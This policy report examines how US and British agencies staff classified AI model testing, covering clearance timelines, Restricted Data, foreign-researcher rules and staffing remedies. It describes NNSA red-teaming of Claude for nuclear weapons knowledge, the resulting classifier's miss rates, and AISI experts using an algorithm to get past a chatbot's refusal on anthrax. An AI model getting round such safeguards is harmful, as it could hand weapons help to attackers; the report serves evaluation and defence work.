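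The Energy Department took an average of 109 days to process a first Top Secret clearance in the second quarter of fiscal year 2023, according to ClearanceJobs. Defense contractors waited 243 days in summer 2026. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the department's figure is three years older and may leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) reported that adjudication had become modestly faster.

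The laboratories can hire people first and clear them afterward. Los Alamos National Laboratory's advertisement for a records job, *Freedom of Information Act Analyst 4*, lists a Q clearance and adds, "Position will be cleared to this level". CAISSI's cyber and biology notices, by contrast, were open only to people who already had a clearance. If Los Alamos advertises AI testing jobs the way it advertised the records job, it can consider every qualified citizen.

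New employees do unclassified work, if there is any, while they wait for their clearances. ClearanceJobs' *Working on Unclassified Work While Waiting for Clearance to Be Adjudicated* (2026) suggests using the time to learn the context of the job and get to know colleagues. A laboratory with a large open research program should find it easier than a small testing center to keep a new AI engineer busy for four months or more.

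Sandia's rules allow random drug testing of anyone who has a Q or L clearance, so an engineer who stopped using marijuana to apply could not safely start again once cleared.

### Restricted Data

Most classified information is secret because an official decided that its release would do harm, but Restricted Data is secret automatically, so people call it "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it includes all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium for them, and the use of those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it.

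An AI model might work out part of a nuclear weapon's design from public physics. On the government's reading of the law, that answer would be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it, even if no official had seen it. An AI company that thoroughly tests its own model on nuclear weapons therefore risks producing secrets it has no right to hold.

It is less clear how far the government could enforce this against private citizens. In 1979 it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb written without access to classified documents. A judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court settled the question.

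An L clearance is roughly equivalent to Secret for most information, but it covers Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential. A tester with an L could read a Secret report on a cyber attack but would need a Q to read a Secret question about bomb design. A separate category, Formerly Restricted Data, mostly covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name.

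### Limits on foreign researchers

Foreign citizens can't get a Q or L clearance, but they have long done unclassified research at the laboratories. The Energy Department's Order 142.3A, which Los Alamos cites in its advertisements, governs their access. It distinguishes visits of up to 30 days from longer assignments and requires the laboratory to approve both.

Congress added a stricter rule in section 3112 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. Since April 15, 2025, the rule has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas that directly support the NNSA's work. In December 2025, Congress moved the provision to 10 U.S.C. § 6222 without changing its substance.

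The ban doesn't apply to people with green cards. The Energy Secretary can also waive it, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days in advance that the visit serves national security and that the person will see nothing classified. The person must have passed a background review that found no unreported ties to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries. People from a longer list of "sensitive" countries may enter after a similar review, which Congress wants agencies to finish within 15 days.

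How the rule applies depends on what a facility is used for. Laboratories may partition buildings that serve both weapons work and basic research, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024). An AI group with offices in the open part of such a building might still be able to host a Chinese visitor.

| Machine-learning researcher | Unclassified work for the NNSA on site | Q or L clearance |
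|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a work visa | No, unless the Secretary grants a waiver | No |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | The ban does not apply | No |
| French citizen with a work visa | Yes, if the laboratory approves | No |
| US citizen born in China | Yes | Can apply, but relatives in China may be a serious obstacle |

The ban seems to affect few people. Two months before it took effect, the director of Los Alamos told Congress that about 100 people from the four countries worked there and that the number was falling (Zhang, 2025, *DOE National Labs Describe Impacts from Trump Orders*). Livermore's director counted about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards. Each figure is less than 1 percent of the lab's workforce.

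Chinese citizens could be a larger share of young researchers. Livermore had at most 307 postdoctoral researchers at any time in fiscal year 2025, so if all 60 Chinese citizens had been postdocs, they would have made up about a fifth of them. Neither director gave a breakdown, and there is no public count of how many people left because of the ban.

Visa records are only weak evidence of its effect. Los Alamos filed 133 labor applications required for certain temporary work visas in 2024 and 82 in 2025, according to Ellis' *Los Alamos National Laboratory LCA & H1B Filings*. But it filed just 53 in 2022, long before the ban, and the totals cover all nationalities.

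The ban excludes nobody from classified AI testing, since none of these people could have held a clearance. It does exclude some people who might have built unclassified test software. It could also reduce the number of cleared staff many years from now, because a postdoc who can't enter the laboratory is less likely to stay, become a citizen and apply for a Q clearance. The ban also applies to AI jobs. Los Alamos National Laboratory repeated the restriction in an advertisement for a group that works on statistics and AI.

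The GATE Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the ban to all 17 of the department's laboratories and add Cuba to the list, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Its supporters in Congress point to the number of people who still have access. The department counted about 2,100 Chinese nationals in formal employment and 1,300 on long-term assignments in fiscal year 2025, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). Most of them are probably at the open science laboratories. Argonne alone, which does mostly open research, had a few hundred Chinese citizens in early 2025.

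The department opposed an earlier proposal for a ban at all the laboratories and told FYI, a science policy news service, that such a ban would have "a significant impact". In AI testing, a wider ban would mainly hurt unclassified research that cleared teams might later use.

### Testing Claude for nuclear knowledge

The best public account of a laboratory evaluation concerns Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024 to find out whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that in October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings.

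NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* does not reveal what they found. NNSA and Anthropic then began work on a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, 16 months after the partnership began.

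The NNSA couldn't simply give Anthropic its classified findings, and Anthropic didn't want to give the government its users' conversations. Agency experts therefore used what they learned from the red teaming to write a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons questions from questions about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote it at a classification level they could share with Anthropic's team. It is unclear whether the list was unclassified or some Anthropic staff had clearances.

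Anthropic's staff built the classifier from the list. They also used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked each label. Anthropic then corrected the classifier and repeated the process. The engineers could learn that the classifier had misjudged a prompt without learning the weapons secret that made the prompt dangerous.

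In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful, and the classifier missed 11 of them. Only about 80 were harmless, so the real rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 or 4 percent.

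That uncertainty matters because most real conversations about nuclear weapons are harmless. If ten out of 10,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would produce about 100 false alarms while catching nine or ten real cases. The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic started using it on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless.

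The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who had not been told it was running. Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

This arrangement required few cleared machine-learning specialists, perhaps none, because the NNSA supplied the weapons expertise and Anthropic supplied the knowledge of models. It also took more than a year. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the partnership was also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments, so the test probably did not take all of that time. Even so, the government's new 30-day window for examining a model would have been far too short.

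The method works best when a company wants the government's help. An agency that suspected a company of hiding a dangerous ability could not rely on that company's engineers to build the test. It would need its own cleared specialists.

### Whether the laboratories have enough machine-learning specialists

There are no public figures for how many machine-learning specialists work at the three laboratories, how many of them hold a Q clearance, or how many have left for AI companies. For staffing as a whole, GAO found that the NNSA's contractors had generally recruited and kept enough people to meet their goals. But contractors complained that the NNSA's slow approval of new benefits, such as paid paternity leave, put them at a disadvantage in recruiting.

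Livermore's workforce has leveled off at about 8,800 full-time employees after rapid growth early in the decade, so a new AI testing team might have to draw on existing staff. About 70 percent of employees have been there for ten years or less. Nearly all have used the lab's in-house chatbot, but that doesn't teach them how to measure what a model can do.

Pay is probably a bigger obstacle to hiring AI specialists than to hiring nuclear physicists, who have fewer other employers to choose from. Los Alamos paid its 16,487 workers $2.04 billion in fiscal year 2025, an average of about $124,000. That includes everyone from students to senior scientists, so an experienced AI researcher would earn more, but probably less than at an AI company.

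The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to speed up science with AI, could help or hurt AI staffing at the laboratories. Under NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the Energy Secretary is supposed to apply the program to national security work. The memorandum also calls for new high-security computing facilities and a "test range" for AI, according to Horizon. These projects could attract people who would not otherwise consider a weapons laboratory, and Horizon runs a fellowship to bring in some of them.

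But the program also needs the people who could test models. A machine-learning engineer with a Q clearance could work on fusion, speed up warhead design or test a chatbot for dangerous knowledge. Livermore has three warhead programs under way, so its managers would have good reason to assign the engineer to one of them.

Companies may lend some of the missing expertise. Anthropic's *Genesis Mission partnership* describes possible arrangements in which the company's engineers would support the laboratories' scientists. This would help with research but less with classified tests, because the engineers would need clearances for those. It would also be awkward for a laboratory to depend on a company's engineers while judging whether that company's model is safe.

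Other laboratories in the department have AI researchers too, but moving them to classified work could take months. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Requirements and Policies Manual* describes the lab as an unclassified facility where a limited number of staff need clearances.

The weapons laboratories therefore probably have enough specialists to run a few nuclear-risk tests on AI models with a company's help. There is little evidence that they could test every new frontier model for several kinds of danger within 30 days. They could settle the matter, without revealing weapons secrets, by publishing how many of their cleared staff have trained or evaluated large language models.

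### Should the laboratories take over classified testing?

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in mid-2025 that the Energy Department, the military or the intelligence agencies could evaluate whether AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Horizon makes a similar case for the laboratories because, if CAISI's role shrinks, they would be among the few places in government with a large scientific staff, experience of evaluation and classified computers. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers, such as Los Alamos, to assess models independently.

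OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, and have pushed for CAISI to keep a central role. They object mainly to the NSA. Giving the work to the Energy Department's laboratories would meet part of that objection, because the department is civilian. But weapons laboratories do much of their work in secret, and outside researchers would find their results even harder to check than CAISI's.

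The case for using the laboratories is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Testing AI for nuclear risks has to involve them because few other people are allowed to see the relevant information. They have less of an advantage in cyber testing, since the NSA also has many cleared specialists and Executive Order 14409 gives the Energy Department no role in the new cyber benchmark.

Chemistry and biology testing is harder to assign. Livermore has cleared scientists in both fields, but much of the relevant knowledge is public, and testers at companies and nonprofits have more experience with AI models. Moving all of this testing to Livermore would make some unclassified work depend on clearances it doesn't need. The government could instead keep the unclassified questions at CAISI and send the laboratory only those that require classified information. CAISI's uncleared staff could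 then keep testing while the laboratory's new recruits waited for their clearances.

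## Britain's AI Security Institute: a different set of vetting rules

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. Foreign citizens can get a British clearance for Secret material, but clearance for Top Secret material goes almost entirely to British nationals. AISI requires Top Secret clearance for its chemical and biological team but generally not for its cyber team.

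AISI opened in 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like CAISI, it tests frontier models before and after companies release them.

### The levels of British vetting

Everyone who works for the British government goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), an employment check that does not count as a clearance. The department responsible for a job then decides whether the person also needs national security vetting. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, does most of this vetting. The government's *National security vetting* guidance describes the levels, and the table shows the four that matter most for AISI.

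| Level | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline check (BPSS) | Ordinary government information, and in exceptional cases supervised access to Secret material | Identity, right to work, job history, criminal convictions that people still have to disclose |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Jobs close to public figures at risk, material useful to terrorists, some sensitive sites | The baseline check, a questionnaire, full criminal record, records of the Security Service (MI5) |
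| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to Secret material, occasional supervised access to Top Secret | The same, plus credit history |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material | The same, plus a full review of finances, a long interview and interviews with referees |

SC is therefore roughly equivalent to a US Secret clearance, and DV to Top Secret. But Britain allows more exceptions. A department can give written permission for someone with only the baseline check to see Secret material under supervision, whereas a foreign employee of a US contractor would need a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

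### Residence and citizenship

Neither SC nor DV includes a check for British citizenship. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for some years, because investigators rely heavily on British records. A lack of UK residence is "not necessarily a bar", according to the Welsh Youth Parliament's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), but the checks must provide enough information for a decision.

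Official sources differ on how many years of UK residence an applicant needs. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Careers* page says that SC usually requires at least two years of recent residence and DV at least ten. But AISI's *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* asks DV applicants for only five of the past ten years, including 12 consecutive months. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked for five years for SC and ten for DV in its advertisement for a *National Security Vetting Manager* (2025), though it promised to consider exceptions case by case. An AI researcher who has lived in London for six years could reasonably think DV is impossible after reading the *Careers* page, but apply after reading the *Expression of Interest*.

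The same advertisement shows that foreigners can hold SC, because the vetting manager job required it and was open to Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in Britain, and many EU citizens already living there.

Whether foreign nationals can get DV is less clear. In a 2025 advertisement for a research scientist on its chemical and biological team, AISI wrote that DV was "largely restricted to UK nationals" and that this overrode its usual openness to all nationalities. "Largely" implies that some foreign nationals get DV, but AISI did not explain who. The current advertisement for the same team omits that warning. It gives only the residence rule and a general note that people of any nationality may be able to get a job. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, asked applicants for one DV job to state their nationality at birth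 as well as their current one. DV therefore seems possible but unlikely for a foreign researcher.

The table applies AISI's usual rules to four invented researchers with nothing else of concern in their backgrounds.

| Researcher | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen who has just finished a four-year doctorate in London | Probably | No, too few years in Britain |
| American who has lived in London for 12 years | Probably | Enough years, but citizenship may still be an obstacle |
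| Chinese citizen who arrived last month | Not for about two years | No |
| British citizen back from nine years at a company in California | Usually not for about two years | Not for several years |

The first researcher would be far worse off in the United States, because any clearance there requires citizenship, and an Indian citizen may wait well over a decade after a doctorate to get it. The last researcher would be better off under the US system. An American who came home after nine years in London could apply for a clearance immediately, although investigators might take a long time to check the years abroad.

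### Nationality rules for the job

Nationality matters more for getting a civil service job than for getting SC. Most British civil service jobs are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and to EU citizens with settled status, a form of permanent residence that Britain created when it left the EU. The Commonwealth includes India, Canada, Australia and Nigeria, so the ordinary British rule admits many people whom the American rule excludes.

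AISI follows this rule only for non-technical jobs. For technical jobs, it can hire "almost all nationalities" and will sponsor a visa. An American policy analyst might therefore not qualify for a job at AISI, even though an American or Chinese engineer can test models there.

Individual posts can still be closed to foreigners. According to an AI-generated summary on Effective Altruism's job board, a 2026 AISI vacancy was open only to UK nationals and required SC. Departments can also mark documents for British eyes only, so a foreigner with SC may not be allowed to read every document at that level.

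### AISI's jobs compared with CAISSI's

AISI sets the vetting level for each job, and some posts require only the baseline check. The table compares its published requirements with those for CAISSI.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply for technical jobs | Almost any nationality, with a few exceptions | US citizens |
| Cyber testing | Baseline check, with a strong preference for people who could pass a CTC | Current TS/SCI |
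| Chemical and biological testing | DV, which AISI sponsors after choosing the person | Current TS/SCI |
| Other research | Varies from the baseline check to SC or DV | No clearance mentioned in the notices |
| Residence | Usually two years for SC, five or ten for DV | No fixed number of years |
| Hiring in September 2026 | At least one chemical and biological research job, open until September 6 | None of the six teams by September 30 |

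The difference is largest in cyber testing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, the team builds simulated computer networks for models to attack and tests models before release, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI evidently does not think every cyber tester needs classified intelligence from the first day. But it warns that some roles may require a higher clearance, and the team works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so some members probably see classified material.

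For chemical and biological work, both governments want people cleared to Top Secret. But AISI states that "prior clearance is not required", so a biologist at a company can apply without ever having worked for the government, whereas CAISI's biology notice excluded such applicants.

Such a biologist would probably have to wait to start at AISI, because the current advertisement makes the appointment conditional on completing DV. In 2025, AISI instead made "continued employment" conditional on DV, which suggests that some recruits could start before completing it. People in jobs that need only the baseline check can start once they pass it.

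A political scandal has made early starts less likely for sensitive posts. In April 2026 the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament about the vetting of Peter Mandelson, whom he had appointed ambassador to Washington and later sacked. He quoted evidence that outside appointees are normally cleared before they sign a contract and take up the post (Starmer, 2026, *Keir Starmer*). The government's *DV guidance pack for applicants* advises people not to resign from their current jobs until they hear the decision. A biologist at an AI company who follows this advice keeps a salary during the wait but does no work for AISI.

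The scandal also led the government to suspend departments' power to overrule UKSV's recommendations. The suspension applied first to the Foreign Office, in April, and then to all departments, pending Adrian Fulford's independent review of the vetting system, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarizes parliamentary papers. While the suspension lasts, AISI's department cannot overrule UKSV to clear an indispensable AI specialist.

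### How long British vetting takes

The government says UKSV now meets its targets but does not publish waiting times. The last detailed public figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), which described serious problems in the vetting system. UKSV's target was to finish 85 percent of routine SC cases within 25 days and 85 percent of DV cases within 95 days.

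| | Target | Worst month | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC and SC cases finished within 25 days | 85% | 15% (September 2022) | 36% |
| DV cases finished within 95 days | 85% | 7% (April 2022) | 54% |

Requests for DV rose by 57 percent in a year as the job market recovered from the pandemic, while UKSV had too few staff and an old computer system that regularly stopped working. The Cabinet Office had tried to replace that system, went £9 million over budget without noticing, and wrote off £2.5 million. Nearly a third of DV cases in 2022–23 took more than 180 days, compared with less than 4 percent three years earlier. More applicants were dropping out because they had found other jobs. AI specialists would be especially likely to do this because they have plenty of other offers.

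UKSV recovered partly by putting new DV applicants ahead of people renewing their clearances and postponing most upcoming renewals by a year. The average wait for a new DV fell from 177 days in April 2022 to 98 in November, but the average for a renewal rose from 190 to 255. In May 2023, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee accused the Cabinet Office of failing to give UKSV enough resources (Dunton, 2023, *MPs doubt Cabinet Office's ability to fix security-vetting failings*).

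UKSV's performance has apparently improved since then. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in November 2025 that UKSV had completed its recovery program on April 1, 2024 and was meeting all its targets (*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary questions). He gave the same assurance in April 2026.

But when another member asked for the average SC and DV times, Jarvis gave no numbers and said only that UKSV reviews its targets regularly with the departments it serves, according to Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025). In Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), he said that detailed figures could "prejudice national security". This is hard to accept when allies publish theirs. The Australian vetting agency AGSVA reported in November 2026 that its Negative Vetting 1 clearance, which covers Secret material, had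 taken 70 days over the previous year, the same as its target. The US government publishes averages every quarter, though some have been wrong.

If the British target for DV is still 95 days, most applicants get a decision in less than half the 243 days that US contractors wait on average for a Top Secret clearance. But the two governments may start counting at different points. UKSV can also meet its target while about one in seven applicants waits longer than 95 days, and a researcher who has worked in several countries may well be one of them. Mandelson's vetting took 36 days, over Christmas, but an ambassador's case is a poor guide to how long an AI researcher's will take.

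### What AISI's staff can do without a clearance

Much of AISI's work involves no secrets. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The questions are based on the ways real users try to find out, and the test covers five languages in both text and speech.

RealityTest requires no weapons knowledge or intelligence about adversaries and does not look for software flaws, so none of the usual reasons for classifying a test applies. A researcher who arrived in Britain last month could write the questions, run the models and publish the results after passing the baseline check. Foreign staff may have an advantage, since native speakers are more likely to notice when a question in their language sounds unnatural. AISI has not said who worked on RealityTest or what vetting they had.

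AISI also releases some of its evaluation software for free. It had already released a testing toolkit called Inspect, and in June 2026 it added more of the code its researchers use. People without clearances can use this software to build their own tests, including people who are ineligible for British government jobs.

Even some work on biological weapons can take place in front of journalists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts at AISI trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm of their own. Breaking through a model's safeguards takes skill with AI more than secret knowledge of weapons. Judging whether the answer would help a terrorist is more likely to require classified information, which is probably one reason AISI wants DV for its chemical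 and biological team.

### Why AISI has more technical staff

AISI says on its *About* page that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. These figures may be slightly out of date, because AISI lists Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist on that page but as a former chief scientist on its careers page. CAISSI does not publish a headcount, but its budget could hardly pay for more than 60 people.

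Money is the simplest explanation for the difference. AISI's £66 million budget is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, nearly six times the roughly $15 million CAISI has this year and more than eight times CAISI's regular $10 million appropriation. If AISI paid 100 people its top advertised salary of £145,000, it would spend about £17 million including pension contributions, or a quarter of its budget. The same payroll, about $22 million, would exceed CAISI's entire budget.

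Salaries explain less. AISI's top salary is about $189,000, slightly below the $197,200 maximum for CAISSI's biology job, and its junior staff earn much less than CAISSI's lowest advertised pay. To exceed ordinary civil service pay, AISI adds a "technical allowance" of £68,525 to the £76,475 base salary at its top level. This makes it more competitive in London, though companies such as Google DeepMind still pay more.

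AISI also makes applying fairly easy. Technical candidates submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. AISI's parent department advertised for a vetting manager to work mainly on the institute's cases and move them along "as quickly and effectively as possible". Recruits get access to unreleased models, can use large government computers and can publish their work. CAISI can also offer access to unreleased models, but not the chance to publish assessments of models.

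The nationality rule must help too, although AISI does not publish how many of its staff are foreign. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so hiring only its own citizens would hurt it more. It would also lose researchers who came to London from abroad to study or to work at an AI company. But by September 2026 CAISSI had stopped hiring even Americans, so opening its jobs to foreigners would not have filled them. The budget therefore probably explains most of the difference in size, while the nationality rule gives AISI a better choice of people for the jobs it can afford.

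That advantage is smallest in the chemical and biological team, where DV excludes most foreigners. With the same funding, AISI might find those jobs harder to fill than CAISI would, because Britain has fewer citizens to choose from. But AISI can consider any citizen who meets the residence rule, even one who has never held a clearance.

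## Ways to staff classified work faster

An agency with 30 days to test a new AI model cannot wait for the usual clearance process. The agency could clear outside experts before it needs them, or divide the work so that fewer people need clearances. It could also speed up the process, admit more non-citizens, borrow staff from AI companies or classify less. Agencies have tried parts of most of these remedies, but there is little evidence on how well any would work for AI testing.

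### Clearing people in advance

The most detailed proposal is a national AI reserve corps, which the Institute for Law & AI described in *Building AI Surge Capacity* in November 2025. Members would keep their jobs at companies, universities and nonprofits. The government would clear them ahead of time, train them together and call them up in an emergency, such as a hostile group using a model to attack computer networks.

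The institute's researchers based the proposal on interviews and a comparison of federal hiring rules on points such as speed, pay and conflicts of interest. They found that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. They estimated that a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes at least six months, and often a year or more. That is longer than the official averages, which leave out the separate approval for intelligence material. The researchers did not try to solve the citizenship problem.

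Members of a reserve would go through the clearance process before they were needed, though each stage would take as long as it does now. They would be "special government employees", a category for people who work for the government for up to 130 days a year. A 30-day test takes about 21 working days, so one member could work full-time on six tests a year.

Agencies are not allowed to clear people just in case they need them, so the institute suggests first giving reservists "zero-hour" jobs or contracts, which pay only for hours worked. An agency could then sponsor them, but under the 1995 order on clearances it would still have to show a foreseeable need for access. The institute also proposes regular joint exercises, perhaps twice a year, which would probably create that need if they used classified material.

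The institute puts the price of a first Top Secret clearance at just over $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost a little more than $1 million. Pay, training and a permanent office would cost much more. The security risk is that 200 more people could leak secrets, although each would have passed the usual checks.

The reserve would still exclude non-citizens and current drug users. Some eligible people would decline because they would have to report foreign travel and avoid illegal drugs all year in return for a few weeks of work. Others might be unavailable when the government called. For example, a company whose model had caused the emergency would want to keep its best safety researchers.

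The United States has tried a similar reserve before. During the Cold War, the National Defense Executive Reserve signed up volunteers, mostly from industry, to help run the government in a national emergency, but the government never activated it. According to the institute, auditors reported in 1983 that the reserve had few members, little money, uneven training and vague job assignments. The law that allows it is still in force, but no agency has a unit.

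On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve's future members as "top non-governmental experts". The memorandum does not say how many there would be, who would pay them or whether they would get clearances in advance.

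The deadline was October 3. By early December, the government did not appear to have announced any members, budget or rules for the reserve. OPM may still have met the deadline, since setting up a planning group would count as initiating efforts.

Trump told OPM to coordinate the reserve with the Department of Homeland Security, which could make recruiting harder. Researchers at leading AI companies told the institute they would be less likely to join a program sponsored by that department. They objected to some of its work and to its reputation for bureaucracy.

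Two days after the deadline, the White House gave its AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton also leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. He is also responsible for clearance policy, so he could decide how reservists get cleared without waiting for another official to agree.

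### Splitting the work

Uncleared researchers can build the software for a classified test and check it on a proxy test, a set of harmless questions that resemble the classified ones. A small cleared team then adds the real questions.

Using unclassified proxy questions in place of the secret ones for part of the work reduces the number of people who need clearances, and non-citizens can do that part. It requires little beyond the time to write a second set of questions. The main security risk is that the proxy questions could reveal what the secret ones are about.

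Good proxies already exist for some subjects. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI released WMDP, a public test with more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its writers chose knowledge related to weapons or a step towards them, and removed questions they thought too dangerous to publish.

An agency could also use a proxy to decide which models to put through a classified test. If it examines 40 models a year and only ten do well on the proxy, the cleared team would have a quarter of the work. But the team would miss any model that did badly on the proxy and well on the classified test, so it should also test a few of the other 30.

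The best-documented split team is the one from Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) that built Claude's nuclear safeguard.

Splitting a team between cleared and uncleared staff makes debugging harder. If the scoring program misreads one answer in 20, someone who reads 20 of the model's answers has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one scoring error, and would have to read about 60 to have a 95 percent chance. The programmer would normally do this checking. On a classified test, a cleared chemist may have to do it instead, and may not recognize a software error.

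The builders also can't learn from the model's failures. A model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge, or because the tester worded the question badly. An experienced evaluator looks at the failed reply, rewrites the prompt and tries again, sometimes many times. If that evaluator can't see the reply, the test may make a dangerous model look safe.

Cleared staff can pass back some information, such as an error code or the length of a reply. They can also describe a failure in general terms, as the NNSA did. But a split team works much better when at least one cleared member understands the software, so agencies would still need a few people with both a clearance and software expertise.

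### Faster processing and common rules on drugs

An agency could ask investigators to process AI testers first. The institute wants the government to have a fast track ready for emergencies, and more money for investigators. It also suggests that agencies decide on suitability and clearance eligibility at the same time.

For defense contractors, a fast track would have to cover adjudication as well as investigation. Halving the time for both would reduce the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance from 243 days to about 132. That would help a company hiring for next season's tests, but the wait would still be more than four times as long as the 30-day window.

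A small fast track would barely affect other applicants. Two hundred AI testers would make up less than 0.2 percent of the investigation backlog of 121,000 cases. But if agencies opened it to every engineer who works with AI, the fast track would soon have a backlog too.

Speed can also make investigations worse. The Justice Department accused USIS, once the government's largest background-check contractor, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations between 2008 and 2012 without fully reviewing them, in order to increase its revenue. In 2015 USIS agreed to give up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it. The company had also helped vet Edward Snowden, who later leaked secrets from the National Security Agency. An AI fast track should therefore reduce the time files spend waiting, without skipping interviews or reviews.

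Interim clearances could save more time. Experts told the institute they can cut the wait by several months, and one said the Defense Department had begun issuing them within days or weeks. But another said some agencies restrict interim access so much that it is of little use. If agencies agreed on what an interim clearance allows, a tester could start on Secret chemistry questions early. Interim clearances would help less with AI tests that involve nuclear information or sensitive intelligence, where interim access is much narrower.

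Interim staff could see secrets before investigators find a serious problem. Agencies could reduce this risk by giving them only the questions for one test and leaving out any that would still be dangerous years later.

A common look-back period across agencies would help some applicants who have used drugs. Experts told the institute that some agencies accept almost no past drug use, while others discount use from several years ago. The institute suggests shorter look-back periods for highly qualified AI specialists, or clearer rules on waivers.

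Using the same abstinence period for everyone would be fairer and probably easier to defend. An AI specialist who took LSD last year is no more reliable than a translator who did the same. A common period would also give prospective applicants a clear answer. No such rule could admit current users, because Congress has barred them.

### More non-citizens

Congress or the president could let more non-citizens see classified information, or help the ones the government needs become citizens sooner. The first would mean widening the Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which now excludes Top Secret material, intelligence and nuclear weapons data. A wider LAA might let a Canadian or Australian engineer see intelligence that the United States already shares with their government.

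Allied governments can also vouch for their own citizens. A British official with a British clearance can see American secrets that the United States has agreed to release to Britain. The US testing center could use this arrangement in joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute, so that British testers would not need an American investigation. The arrangement would not help a British researcher who has lived in California for ten years and has no British clearance.

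The United States has given foreign specialists special treatment before, with mixed results.

| Program | What it did | Relevance to AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Paperclip, from 1945 | Brought more than 1,500 German and Austrian specialists to work for the government | Wernher von Braun led work on Army missiles for years before he became a citizen in 1955 |
| CIA Act, 1949 | Lets officials admit up to 100 people a year as permanent residents for national security reasons | Could shorten the wait for a green card, but not the wait for citizenship |
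| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, 1992 | Offered up to 750 green cards to weapons and technology experts without requiring a job offer | The closest model for recruiting a group of technical specialists |
| MAVNI, 2009 to 2016 | Recruited more than 10,000 immigrants with medical or language skills into the armed forces | Many became citizens within months instead of years |

Operation Paperclip is a poor model for vetting because officials hid or played down some recruits' Nazi records. MAVNI (Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest) shows both the benefit and the risk of moving quickly. The Pentagon stopped taking MAVNI recruits in 2016 because of security concerns. That year Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese engineering graduate in Chicago, enlisted through the program and falsely denied any contact with a foreign government. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an agent of China.

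One case among more than 10,000 recruits is weak evidence of how risky the others were, but it does suggest that the government should finish its checks before it grants citizenship or access. That would make the program slower, though still much faster than the ordinary route to citizenship.

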